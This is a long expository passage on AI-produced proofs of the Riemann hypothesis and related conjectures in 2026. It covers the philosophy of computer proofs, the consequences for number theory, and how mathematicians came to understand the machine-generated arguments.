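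In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) accepts that mathematicians have to be pragmatic and let machines amplify their reasoning, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. Long before Alpöge's proof, extensive numerical calculations had suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. These calculations resemble experiments on the zeta function, since they examine only some of its zeros. The Lean proof covers all of them, so if checking it is an experiment at all, it is an experiment on the computers.

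### Relying on someone else's word

Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have read the joint statement or heard about it from a colleague, but have not compiled the proof themselves. Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed an account of how people can get knowledge from what others tell them, and extended it to computers.

His account rests on a distinction between justification and entitlement, which *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes as the groundwork for most of his arguments. We have a justification for a belief when we can cite good reasons for it. An entitlement makes a belief reasonable even if we cannot cite any reasons. A small child who sees a dog is entitled to believe that a dog is there, although the child could not explain why eyes are reliable.

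Burge argued that we are entitled to rely on what other people tell us unless something counts against it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he reasoned that speech and writing are signs of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge held that we can know each step a priori, and that someone who learns a theorem from a colleague can therefore know it a priori too. Evidence can still defeat such an entitlement, such as evidence that the colleague is unreliable (*A Priori Testimony Revisited*, 2013).

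An obvious objection is that we have to see or hear the colleague's words. Burge compared this with memory. In a long proof we rely on our memory of the earlier lines, but that memory only keeps the reasoning available and isn't evidence for the theorem. He thought perception likewise makes the colleague's words available without being evidence for the theorem. In 1998 he extended the argument to computers, which he treated as another resource that reason can draw on, and concluded that a person could know a theorem a priori from a computer proof. He argued similarly that if an intelligible message gives us an a priori reason to suppose it has a rational source, it also gives us a reason to believe that other minds exist.

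Burge later decided that he had made a large mistake, and that everything we learn from other people is at least slightly empirical because it depends on perception. We rarely notice this dependence because perception is so reliable. He kept his more important claim, that we are entitled to believe what we are told without first collecting evidence that the speaker is reliable. On this corrected view, Tymoczko is right that people know the four-colour theorem partly through experience. But a student who takes a teacher's word for Pythagoras's theorem also knows it partly through experience, so Tymoczko's point is much less alarming.

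Burge's account also distinguishes the Riemann hypothesis, which people can accept without trusting Claude, from the Hodge theorem that Dongryul Kim uses. When the Financial Times interviewed Kim, he had OpenAI's announcement and a paper that perhaps nobody had understood. OpenAI had already withdrawn or repaired other papers from the same release, which weakens the entitlement to trust the model about the rest. Kim could therefore reasonably hope that the theorem was true without yet knowing it.

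### Convincing an expert who trusts nobody

In their November article, De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives a reason for belief that does not depend on anyone's word. In practice mathematicians trust one another all the time, but in principle any of them could check the proof. Easwaran bases a test on a similar idea in *Probabilistic proofs and transferability*. A proof is transferable if an expert who considers it can become convinced of the theorem by the proof alone.

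Easwaran was answering a puzzle from Don Fallis. Mathematicians accept proofs that are long, incomplete or partly done by computer, even though any of these might contain a mistake. But they generally reject probabilistic proofs, even when the chance of error is tiny. For example, to test whether a large odd number is prime, we can pick a smaller number at random and do a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, but a number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks, so its chance of passing 20 random tests is less than one in a trillion.

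Suppose an author publishes a list of 20 picks for which a number passed. A reader can redo all 20 calculations, but cannot tell from the list whether the author chose the picks at random or because the number would pass with them. For instance, 2047 equals 23 × 89, yet it passes if we pick 2. The reader has to trust the author about the choice, so the proof is not transferable. Fallis later replied that this doesn't explain why mathematicians reject such proofs altogether. The example does show that a very small chance of error is not enough to make an argument transferable.

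Nobody has to trust what Alpöge or Claude says about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the files are public and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. A sceptic who distrusts the existing checkers can write another one. Appel made a similar offer to doubters in 1984, when he called the four-colour proof "easily replicable" and said they could write their own program and type in the inputs.

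Whether the proof is transferable then depends on what counts as considering it. If an expert has to go through the steps personally, it is not transferable, but neither is any proof that includes a vast computer calculation, and Easwaran wants to count the ones that mathematicians accept. If considering a proof can include running a program on it, the proof is transferable, and Easwaran's own examples favour this reading. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, suggests that the counterpart of transferability in science is the replication of experiments. Rerunning Lean looks rather like replication, though it convinces the expert without teaching them any ideas about the zeta function.

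### Known, proved and solved

The arguments firmly support the view that a computer proof gives knowledge even if no one understands it. Tymoczko and Prawitz disagreed with their critics about what kind of knowledge it gives, but neither denied that it gives knowledge. Someone who has checked the formal statement and rerun the proof knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and other people can learn it from them. Failing Shanker's requirement that we grasp the rule connecting the steps is a reason not to call the argument a proof, but not a reason to doubt the result.

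The Lean files also deserve to be called proofs. De Toffoli and Duede allow that a Lean formalisation is a logical proof, and decline only to call it "genuine". A critic who denies that it is a proof at all would have to explain why a written argument counts as rigorous when somebody could formalise it, while the formalisation itself does not. Calling the files formal proofs avoids most of the dispute, since nobody expects a formal proof to explain anything.

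De Toffoli and Duede's strongest claim is that AI has not solved the problem, though premise 4 is too sweeping. People who ask whether a particular number is prime often want only the answer, so a correct answer solves their problem. The Jacobian conjecture was closer to this case, because many mathematicians had hoped it was true and three lines of algebra showed that it was false. Most number theorists already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and had been proving theorems that assume it for decades. The proof made them certain of something they already believed. They had also hoped to find out why the zeros lie on the line, but they had learned nothing about that when the check finished.

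## What can mathematicians do with a theorem whose proof they cannot explain?

Mathematicians routinely use theorems without knowing the proofs. In black-box use, they read the statement, check that its conditions hold and apply it, as group theorists have long done with the classification of the finite simple groups. Using the result of Alpöge's proof this way takes very little reading. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the release, two of its 175,187 files contain the whole claim. One states four propositions, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing theorems from the other files.

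### From the Hodge theorem to finite fields

Dongryul Kim could use OpenAI's theorem to simplify his research without following its proof, because he needed only the statement. Number theorists can use that statement when they move a problem from the complex numbers to a finite field. One such field consists of the remainders 0 to 4, with arithmetic modulo 5. In that field, the equation y² = x³ − x has seven solutions, including x = 2, y = 1, because 2³ − 2 = 6 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, which equals 1².

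A smaller variety inside an abelian variety has equations, so we can reduce it modulo 5 in the same way. A Hodge class is only a cohomology class, and it has no equations to reduce unless it comes from smaller varieties. Pierre Deligne proved in 1982 that Hodge classes on abelian varieties behave in many respects as if they came from smaller varieties, and number theorists have often used his theorem to work around the lack of equations. They then have to check that this substitute is good enough for each purpose. If OpenAI's theorem is right, they can skip the workaround for CM abelian varieties.

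The same statement also has a much larger consequence, the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields. This conjecture uses the Frobenius map, because there are no Hodge classes over finite fields. For arithmetic modulo p, the map raises every coordinate to the power p. If the equations of a smaller variety have coefficients in the field, the map sends that variety to itself, so its class stays fixed after a standard rescaling. John Tate conjectured the converse, that every fixed class is a combination of classes of smaller varieties. We can find the number of independent fixed classes on an abelian variety by counting its points, so if the conjecture is true, we could also find the number of independent classes of smaller varieties this way.

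James Milne proved in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields. The CM case is enough because every abelian variety over a finite field is essentially the reduction of a CM one. If the Hodge classes on the CM variety come from its subvarieties, we can reduce those too. This doesn't produce all the classes covered by the Tate conjecture, because reduction can create new ones. Milne showed that divisors supply the missing classes, and Tate had proved his conjecture for divisors on abelian varieties in 1966.

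Milne could do this without knowing how to prove the Hodge conjecture for CM varieties. His half of the argument is a published proof that specialists can read, but the other half is OpenAI's unconfirmed paper. A careful author who uses the Tate conjecture for these varieties therefore still has to write "assuming OpenAI's theorem".

### A primality test that no longer needs an assumption

GRH has a longer list of consequences. One of the simplest concerns the random primality test that 2047 passes when the number picked is 2. In 1976 Gary Miller published a version of the test that makes no random picks.

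Suppose n is an odd prime and a is a smaller positive number. By Fermat's little theorem, aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by n. The only remainders whose square is 1 are 1 and n − 1. For 2047 we have n − 1 = 2 × 1023, so if 2047 were prime, a¹⁰²³ would leave remainder 1 or 2046. With a = 2 it does, because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves remainder 1 and 1023 is a multiple of 11. With a = 3 the remainder is 1565, so 2047 is not prime. (If n − 1 is divisible by 4, the test has more square roots to look at, but the idea is the same.)

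To prove that a number n is prime this way, we need to know how many values of a, or bases, to try. If n is not prime, there is a Dirichlet character, a periodic function whose value at a product is the product of its values, that equals 1 at every base that passes. If all the small bases passed, the character would equal 1 at all the small primes. But GRH for the character's L-function implies that the character's values at the primes soon start to cancel, so they cannot all be 1 for long. In 1990, Eric Bach proved that if GRH holds and n is not prime, some base up to 2(ln n)² fails. For a 100-digit number, ln n is about 230, which gives about 106,000 bases. A computer can try them all in seconds.

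Alpöge's theorem removes the assumption. Someone writing the program needs only the expression 2(ln n)² and doesn't have to know why the zeros lie on the line.

The practical gain is small, though, because fast unconditional tests already existed. In 2002, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of digits, and other methods can prove that a typical 100-digit prime is prime in a fraction of a second. Miller's test does have a better running-time guarantee for very long numbers. Doubling the number of digits multiplies its running time by roughly 16, compared with 64 for the best version of the 2002 test.

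### How much of the hypothesis does each result need?

Mathematicians could already draw some of these consequences before November. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, while the full hypothesis rules out those above 1/2. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that this weaker result already gives, in a sense, most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis.

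These consequences may follow in a much weaker form. With 7/8 in place of 1/2, the bound on the number of bases to try in Miller's test grows from about (ln n)² to about (ln n)⁸. For a 100-digit number, that is about 8 × 10¹⁸ bases. A theorist would still call the test fast, since its running time grows as a fixed power of the number of digits, but nobody could run it on a number that size.

Frei, Sofos and Widmer (2026), in *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups and small generators*, worked out the consequences for number fields. We get a number field by adding the root of a polynomial, such as √−5 or ∛10, to the ordinary fractions. Each field has its own version of the zeta function, called the Dedekind zeta function, which tracks the field's primes. Lagarias and Odlyzko showed in 1977 how to count those primes accurately if the zeros of these functions lie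 on the line. Frei and colleagues traced where the 1977 argument uses the position of the zeros and replaced the line with a weaker boundary.

One result limits how far we have to search for a prime of a given type. If no zeros have real part above 1 − δ, the search can stop at about (ln Δ)^(1/δ), where Δ is the discriminant, a measure of the field's size. The best known value of δ changed quickly in October. Cureton and Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, used Axiom's AI system to prove the first boundary 1 − δ that holds for every number field, and later improved it. Liu (2026), in *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields*, then lowered it further.

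| Source of the boundary | No zeros with real part above | Power of ln Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Cureton and Thorner, first version | 1 − 1/6000 | 6,000 |
| Cureton and Thorner, improved | 31/32 | 32 |
| Liu | 0.87489 | about 8 |
| The full hypothesis | 1/2 | 2 |

Another result from Frei and colleagues is equally strong in every row. Unique factorisation fails in some number fields. For instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly it fails. For fields of degree five, the result lowers the general bound on the number of class group elements whose fifth power is the identity, from about Δ to the power 0.5 to about Δ to the power 0.475. The proof needs many suitable primes below a fixed power of Δ, and any power of ln Δ, even the 6,000th, is smaller than that once Δ is large enough. So Radziwiłł's remark is exactly right for class groups but needs a large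 qualification for Miller's test.

Frei and colleagues had not checked the AI proofs, so they stated their theorems with the condition "if there are no zeros beyond this boundary". *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) instead accepts the AI proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and uses the hypothesis in place of an older estimate to get stronger theorems.

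### Why Artin's conjecture did not follow

The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits. For a prime p, the cycle of 1/p has at most p − 1 digits, so the cycle of 1/7 has full length, while that of 1/13 has only six of a possible 12 digits. When the cycle has full length, number theorists call the base a primitive root modulo p. Gauss asked how often this happens, and in 1927 Emil Artin conjectured that it happens for infinitely many primes in base 10 and in every other base that is not a perfect square.

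*A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2026) recounts that Gupta and Murty found 13 numbers of which at least one must satisfy the conjecture. Roger Heath-Brown later showed that at least one of 2, 3 and 5 does. Neither proof identifies which. In 1967 Christopher Hooley had proved the whole conjecture assuming a generalised Riemann hypothesis, so a reader might expect Alpöge's theorem to have settled it.

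Alpöge's theorem does not cover all the functions Hooley needs. The decimal expansion of 1/p has a cycle shorter than p − 1 digits exactly when, for some prime q that divides p − 1, the number 10 leaves the same remainder as a qth power when divided by p. For p = 13 this happens with q = 2, since 6² = 36 leaves remainder 10. For each q, Hooley counts the primes p for which this happens. These counts depend on the Dedekind zeta function of the smallest number field that contains all the complex qth roots of 10. For q = 2 this function is the Riemann zeta function times a Dirichlet L-function, so Alpöge's theorem covers it. For every larger q the function has factors of another kind, which the theorem does not cover.

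A weaker boundary would not be enough for Hooley's argument either. If the zeros lie on the line, the error in each count of primes up to x is about √x. Hooley adds the errors for all q up to almost √x, and the total stays just below the number of primes he wants to find. If the boundary were 7/8, each error could be as large as x to the power 7/8. He could then add the errors only for q up to x to the power 1/8, and his other methods do not cover all the larger q.

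The names of the hypotheses make this difference easy to miss. Johnston and Naik (2026), in *The least prime with a given primitive root*, specify that Hooley assumed "the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis (GRH) for Dedekind zeta functions". The paper about the large sieve calls his assumption GRH, which is also the usual name for what Alpöge proved. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, avoids the confusion by arranging the statements as a ladder, with the extended hypothesis as the third rung.

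### Can the proof reach Hooley's fields?

Alpöge expected the method to reach the extended hypothesis with more time. Nine days after his announcement, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to totally real fields and CM fields. In a totally real field, every root of the defining polynomial is real. A CM field is a totally real field with a suitable square root of a negative number added. The Lean code derives the theorem from three published results that it assumes without proof, so anyone who uses the theorem also relies on those results.

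Hooley's fields are neither totally real nor CM when q is larger than 2. For q = 3, the field contains the three cube roots of 10, and only one of them is real, so the field is not totally real. It is not CM either, because complex conjugation in a CM field commutes with every other symmetry, and in this field rotating the three roots and then conjugating gives a different result from conjugating and then rotating. So at the end of November the widened theorem still did not complete Hooley's proof.

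OpenAI's October release included another approach to Artin's conjecture, and Cureton and Thorner built on one of its theorems. But Johnston and Naik, writing the same month, still described Artin's statement as a conjecture and named Hooley's conditional proof as the most notable result.

The statement of Alpöge's theorem doesn't show whether the proof will extend, but even a brief description of the method helps. Axiom Math compares two estimates on abelian varieties whose complex multiplication comes from a quadratic extension of the field. Such an extension would normally be a CM field, and every field inside a CM field is either totally real or CM itself. Hooley's fields are neither when q is larger than 2, so they have no such extension. This probably explains why the theorem doesn't cover them, and it suggests that a proof for Hooley's fields will have to make the comparison somewhere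 other than on these abelian varieties.

Axiom's paper is partial evidence that a company with a strong AI system can extend a theorem before its staff understand the whole proof. The paper's page on Hexagon, a site for mathematics papers, describes the text as a mix of human and AI writing and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". But a person or an AI system still had to work with the proof itself, which a user who has only the statement cannot do.

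### How much news was the answer?

Most experts expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so they were not very surprised to learn that it is. Information theory measures such surprise in bits. If we gave an outcome probability p, learning that it happened gives us log₂(1/p) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss gives us one bit.

Suppose experts gave the hypothesis a 99 per cent chance of being true. A proof would then carry log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits of information, while a refutation would have carried log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, more than 400 times as much. The 99 per cent is only an illustration. At 90 per cent, a proof would carry 0.15 bits and a refutation 3.3. On any figure like these, experts learned very little from knowing only that the hypothesis was true, whereas the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was news to everyone who had hoped for a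 proof.

The calculation covers only how surprising the answer was, so it understates what number theorists gained. A theorem that begins "assume GRH" shows that GRH implies some result, but that doesn't make the result 99 per cent proved. Until November, nobody could assert the result without the assumption. Mathematicians can now drop the assumption from results that depend on GRH for Dirichlet L-functions.

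Small doubts also add up. If an argument depends on 20 independent conjectures, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 82 per cent. Certainty about a statement is therefore worth more to someone who wants to build on it than to someone who only wants to know whether it is true.

### The risks of building on a black box

A user who cannot see why a theorem holds depends entirely on its exact wording. Users of Miller's test, for example, rely on the formal statements of GRH that Rubinstein examined, and these do not cover zeros with real part 0. One of the simplest Dirichlet L-functions, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, has such zeros. It is the zeta function with the even numbers left out, and it equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ) times the zeta function. The first factor is zero at s = 0 and at points about 9.06 apart in both directions along the line with real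 part 0. Artificial Wasteland mentions a column of such zeros. Somebody who remembers GRH as "all the zeros have real part 1/2" and relies on that in a formula that adds up all the zeros will get the wrong total.

The words "CM abelian varieties" matter in the same way. Cao repeats a rumour that OpenAI has found a counterexample to the full Hodge conjecture. If a counterexample exists, a paper that applied the theorem to varieties outside the CM case could have a false result.

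Mathematicians who use a theorem as a black box also don't know where it nearly fails. People who prove a theorem themselves usually remember which stronger versions did not work, and why. OpenAI's October papers contain little of this information. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

Liu's work shows what mathematicians can learn by examining a proof. A reader of OpenAI's theorem about the boundary 7/8 could not tell whether that number was a real obstacle or the result of a careless estimate. Liu varied the parameters in the proof, added an improved estimate from Xu and Sang, and moved the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874887. The gain is tiny, but Liu also proved that this system of estimates cannot lower the boundary any further. Anyone who wants a better boundary now knows to look for a new method, and Liu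 has since used one.

If nobody has checked the theorem, it may be false, and the error will spread to everything built on it. OpenAI warned in its notes on the October release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Mathematicians have little protection against such errors if they trust these papers as they would a trusted colleague's published work. They often find mistakes when they read a proof closely to adapt it, but they are less likely to do this when the paper is very hard to read and the theorem's statement already gives them what they need.

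Errors could spread quickly to later papers. Within two weeks of the October release, Cureton and Thorner had extended an argument in it to all number fields, and Liu had used constructions from one of OpenAI's preprints to sharpen their result. Lean proofs support most of that chain, but Liu's own formalisation was still in progress. The Hodge theorem had no Lean proof when Peel wrote about it. If its proof has a gap that nobody can fill, the Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields becomes unproved again, as do any later results that depend on it. Milne's theorem would still hold, because he stated it as an implication.

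Authors can limit the damage by stating the doubtful theorem explicitly as an assumption, as Milne and Frei's team did. OpenAI set up protocols for revising and citing its papers, so authors can also record which version they used. Lean automates much of this bookkeeping. A user can enter the Hodge theorem as an axiom, and Lean will then list it under every result that depends on it.

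## Can a machine proof be turned into one that people understand?

Someone who uses a theorem as a black box can hope that somebody else will come to understand its proof. Digestion is the work of turning an existing proof into one that mathematicians understand, and it had gone much further for some AI proofs of 2026 than for others. On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao (2026) listed three new results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

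The proof at the top, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, showed that a fluid without friction, as described by the Euler equations, can blow up in finite time even if no outside force pushes it. They used AI heavily but wrote a paper that people can read. Next came Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of the same thing for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. Tao called this paper "technically human-readable" and said its general strategy was clear. The proof starts from a numerical solution that nearly repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close by. Experts had expected something like this might work, but somebody still had to write the proof up properly.

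GRH came last because Alpöge had released only Lean code. After a very early look, Tao could say only that the proof seemed to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

All three results had Lean proofs, and Alpöge worked on all three, so neither the machine check nor the author explains the order. The Euler paper gave readers an argument written for them. The Navier-Stokes paper gave them a rough text and a plan they recognised, and the GRH proof gave them neither.

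### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis in two weeks

Mathematicians had understood another long AI proof a month earlier. On 6 October, OpenAI released a 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. By 19 October, Quanta Magazine had reported that human experts had unpacked the proof. Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology were among them. They had a head start because they had helped to develop techniques that the proof uses, as Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* notes in Dunn's case. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

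The main idea involves the Möbius function, which gives a whole number the value 1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if some prime divides it twice. So 6 gets 1, 30 gets −1 and 12 gets 0. If the sum of these values for all numbers up to D always stays below about D to some power, the zeta function has no zeros with real part above that power. A power of 1 is no use, because a sum of D such terms can't exceed D. A power of 1/2 would give the Riemann hypothesis, but before October nobody could prove the bound for any power below 1.

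*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the methods in OpenAI's release, describes how the proof gets below 1. The proof places the sum in a large family of similar sums, one for each value of a parameter u. The numbers n in these sums have the form a + bω, where ω is a complex cube root of 1. Each term gets an extra factor that records how close u is to being a sixth power modulo n. When u is a sixth power, say of a prime, this factor is 1 for almost every n, so the family contains many near-copies of the original sum.

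Suppose we can bound the total of the squares of all the sums in the family. If the original sum were large, its near-copies would be large too, and together they would break the bound. A rough count shows how much this gives:

- Take about D values of u. About D^(1/6) of them are sixth powers.
- If the terms of a typical sum cancel as well as random signs would, its square is about D, so the squares add up to about D².
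- The D^(1/6) near-copies must fit within this total, so the square of the original sum is at most about D^(11/6), and the sum itself at most about D^(11/12).

The best general estimate for sums of this kind gives only D^(7/3) for the total. The same count would bound the original sum by D^(13/12), which is worse than the trivial bound of D. So the hard part is getting a better estimate for this family.

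The count also explains why OpenAI released a human-edited companion paper with a boundary of 11/12. The main paper lowers this to 7/8 with a further layer of argument, which is incremental according to the survey's initial assessment. The weaker theorem is probably the best place to start for a reader who wants to know why any boundary below 1 is possible.

People soon changed parts of the proof. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) uses the numbers a + bi, where fourth powers naturally replace sixth powers. Its boundary, 599/600, is far weaker than OpenAI's. The author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a first proof, and the author then improved it. Choosing a new number system this way requires some understanding of why the original proof used the old one.

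### Nine pages, rewritten at least six times

OpenAI also proved that Siegel zeros do not exist. These would be zeros of certain Dirichlet L-functions at real numbers extremely close to 1, and number theorists had spent most of a century working around the possibility that they exist. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis also rules them out, but OpenAI found a separate nine-page proof. Banks (2026) wrote out every step of it in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, before Tao posted a sketch of the argument on his blog on 19 October.

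Each of these L-functions comes with a character that gives almost every prime the value 1 or −1, depending on whether a fixed number d is a square modulo that prime. Normally about half of the primes get each value. A Siegel zero would force the value −1 on most primes over a very long range, and the proof shows this is impossible.

It does so with numbers like a + b√d. When d = 5, the prime 3 gets the value −1, because 5 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, and 2 is not a square modulo 3. The cube of 1 + √5 is 16 + 8√5, which differs from 1 − √5 by 15 + 9√5, a multiple of 3. In general, if a prime p has the value −1, raising a + b√d to the power p gives a − b√d modulo p.

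The proof adds √2 and takes many numbers of the form a + b√d + c√2 + e√(2d). It puts products of their powers in an enormous table and extracts a single nonzero whole number from it. Each prime with the value −1 divides this number many times, because one can replace pth powers in the table with numbers with changed signs. If most primes had the value −1, this number would have to be huge, but the entries in the table are too small for that. In Banks's outline, the logarithm of the number would have to be both at least 1 unit and at most about 13/16 of a unit.

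A reader who checks each line may still wonder why the proof uses √2, since the problem does not mention it. There are four ways to choose the signs of √d and √2. A prime with the value −1 always changes the sign of √d, and may or may not change the sign of √2. The proof therefore needs only three versions of each number, the original and two with changed signs, although each number has four coordinates. Banks identifies this mismatch as the source of a factor of 3/4 in the upper bound. The proof needs √2 because with √d alone there would be two versions and two coordinates, and the two bounds would be roughly equal.

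Banks wrote the account with help from Claude, then went through it line by line and took responsibility for all of it. OpenAI's version is a proof by contradiction that uses an infinite sequence of characters, so it gives no explicit constants. Banks rearranged it into a direct argument that gives them.

Kerr (2026) credits a draft of Banks's account with leading to *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*. Kerr drops the table and uses the pigeonhole principle, by which two pigeons must share a hole if there are more pigeons than holes. The pigeons are polynomials. Evaluating a polynomial at the chosen points and dividing each value by a very large number gives a list of remainders, and the possible lists are the holes. Two polynomials must share a list, so their difference has remainder 0 at every chosen point. The values of the difference at these points are too small to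 be nonzero multiples of the large number, so they must all be 0. But a theorem David Masser published in 1981 shows that a polynomial of such low degree cannot be 0 at so many points.

| Account | Length | Main tool | Left to other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 October | 9 pages | A determinant | Many small steps |
| Banks, 11 October | About 19 pages | The same determinant | A few classical facts |
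| Kerr, later in October | About 6 pages | The pigeonhole principle | Masser's theorem |

The shortest account is probably the clearest for a reader who knows Masser's theorem. Other readers have to use the theorem without understanding why it is true, whereas Banks proves the corresponding step with linear algebra and some convex geometry. Banks first made the proof about twice as long, which helped Kerr to make it shorter. By November, *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (2026) listed six accounts besides OpenAI's, by Banks, Barreto, Green, Kerr, Tao and van Dijk.

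In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, published in October, Tao (2026) proposed using an old problem to test which of these versions is strongest. If we add √−d to the ordinary fractions, unique factorisation holds for d = 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163, but not for 5, as the two factorisations of 6 show. Gauss believed that this list was complete, and Kurt Heegner proved it in 1952. A large tenth value of d would create a Siegel zero, so each proof that Siegel zeros don't exist should also limit how large a tenth value could be, without using Heegner's method. Dorian Goldfeld's work gave a limit of e^7000 in 1976, which Joseph Oesterlé later lowered to e^55. Tao invited people to have AI tools extract the best limit from each new write-up, a calculation so tedious that few people would do it by hand for half a dozen proofs. The results would show what each rearrangement gains or loses,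 and a low enough limit would give a new proof of Heegner's theorem.

### How Erdős's conjecture failed

Mathematicians had been even quicker to explain the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing it, and those mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining it.

Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid. Each grid point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, and we can swap the two coordinates and change their signs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes factor further in the complex numbers, as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each and multiplying gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, among others, all at distance √65 from 0. Using more primes of this kind gives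 more choices but makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be larger. For n points, the number of unit distances is only slightly larger than n. Erdős conjectured that, for large n, no arrangement can reach n^1.01, or n to any other fixed power above 1.

The counterexample gets more choices without using more primes. In a number field of high degree, a single small prime can split into many factors, and each pair of factors gives a choice. The points of the arrangement are numbers from such a field, drawn in the plane. The construction needs fields whose degree grows without the discriminant growing too fast, and number theorists have known how to construct such fields since the 1960s. As the degree grows, the number of choices grows as fast as a fixed power of the number of points, which the conjecture had ruled out.

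Number theorists knew all these tools well, but people who study distances in the plane rarely used them. So explaining the proof mostly meant telling one group what another already knew. That may be why people could apply the techniques to the sum-product problem within a week, as Kontorovich recalled.

### Finding the plan in 17 million lines

Readers of the Riemann hypothesis proof first had to make an outline for themselves. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and three stages:

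1. **A ceiling for the primes.** The proof takes certain weighted sums over primes, subtracts their expected size, and shows that a combination of them stays below about √x for every x in some very late stretches of the number line.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the combination above this ceiling, so there are none.
3. **No zeros to the left.** Nontrivial zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so a zero on the left would need a partner on the right.

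The last two stages use well-understood methods. The atlas project had Lean check them separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. This technique helps readers understand any formal proof. If a program assumes a lemma and accepts everything after it, readers know that the difficulty must be in the lemma. Here, nearly all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. That proof uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, as well as deep results about the symmetries of number fields.

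Other volunteers looked for these ideas in the code. The GitHub user jae-63 tried to match each step in Alpöge's timeline of the proof to names in the Lean files, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* plots the matches on its map. It grades them from clear to weak and warns that they are one reader's interpretation, based on searches and partial reading. The map also sorts the files by area of mathematics with an automatic classifier, which agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. Such a map can suggest where to start reading, but it is not good evidence of what a file is for.

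Rubinstein tried to write the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The first draft of the guide, on 21 November, ran to 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. The guide covers only the zeta function and reads like classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. It also lists the inputs that come from the Lean code and the published results that the code uses.

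A specialist can compare each of the thirteen hypotheses with the literature, which nobody could do with 175,187 files. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full. It involves the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve whose arc length leads to the elliptic curve y² = x³ − x. This example lets a reader see all the parts of the construction together before the general case.

Mathematicians could also ask Alpöge about the proof, which Tao thought would help. Alpöge has said that the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved versions of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite fields. To put a limit on the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at each solution. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so the equation cannot have too many solutions. Whole numbers have no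 obvious equivalent of being zero many times over, and the new proof uses the long chain of theta lifts in that role. This comparison would be very hard to work out from the code. But Alpöge can't answer every question, because by the end he could no longer keep up with Claude.

### Is a shorter proof a clearer one?

A far shorter Lean proof appeared on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the original 17 million lines in about 76,000. Rubinstein reports that the statements are identical to Alpöge's and that the new proof passed all six checkers he ran the next day, after five hours. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got the same result on two other machines.

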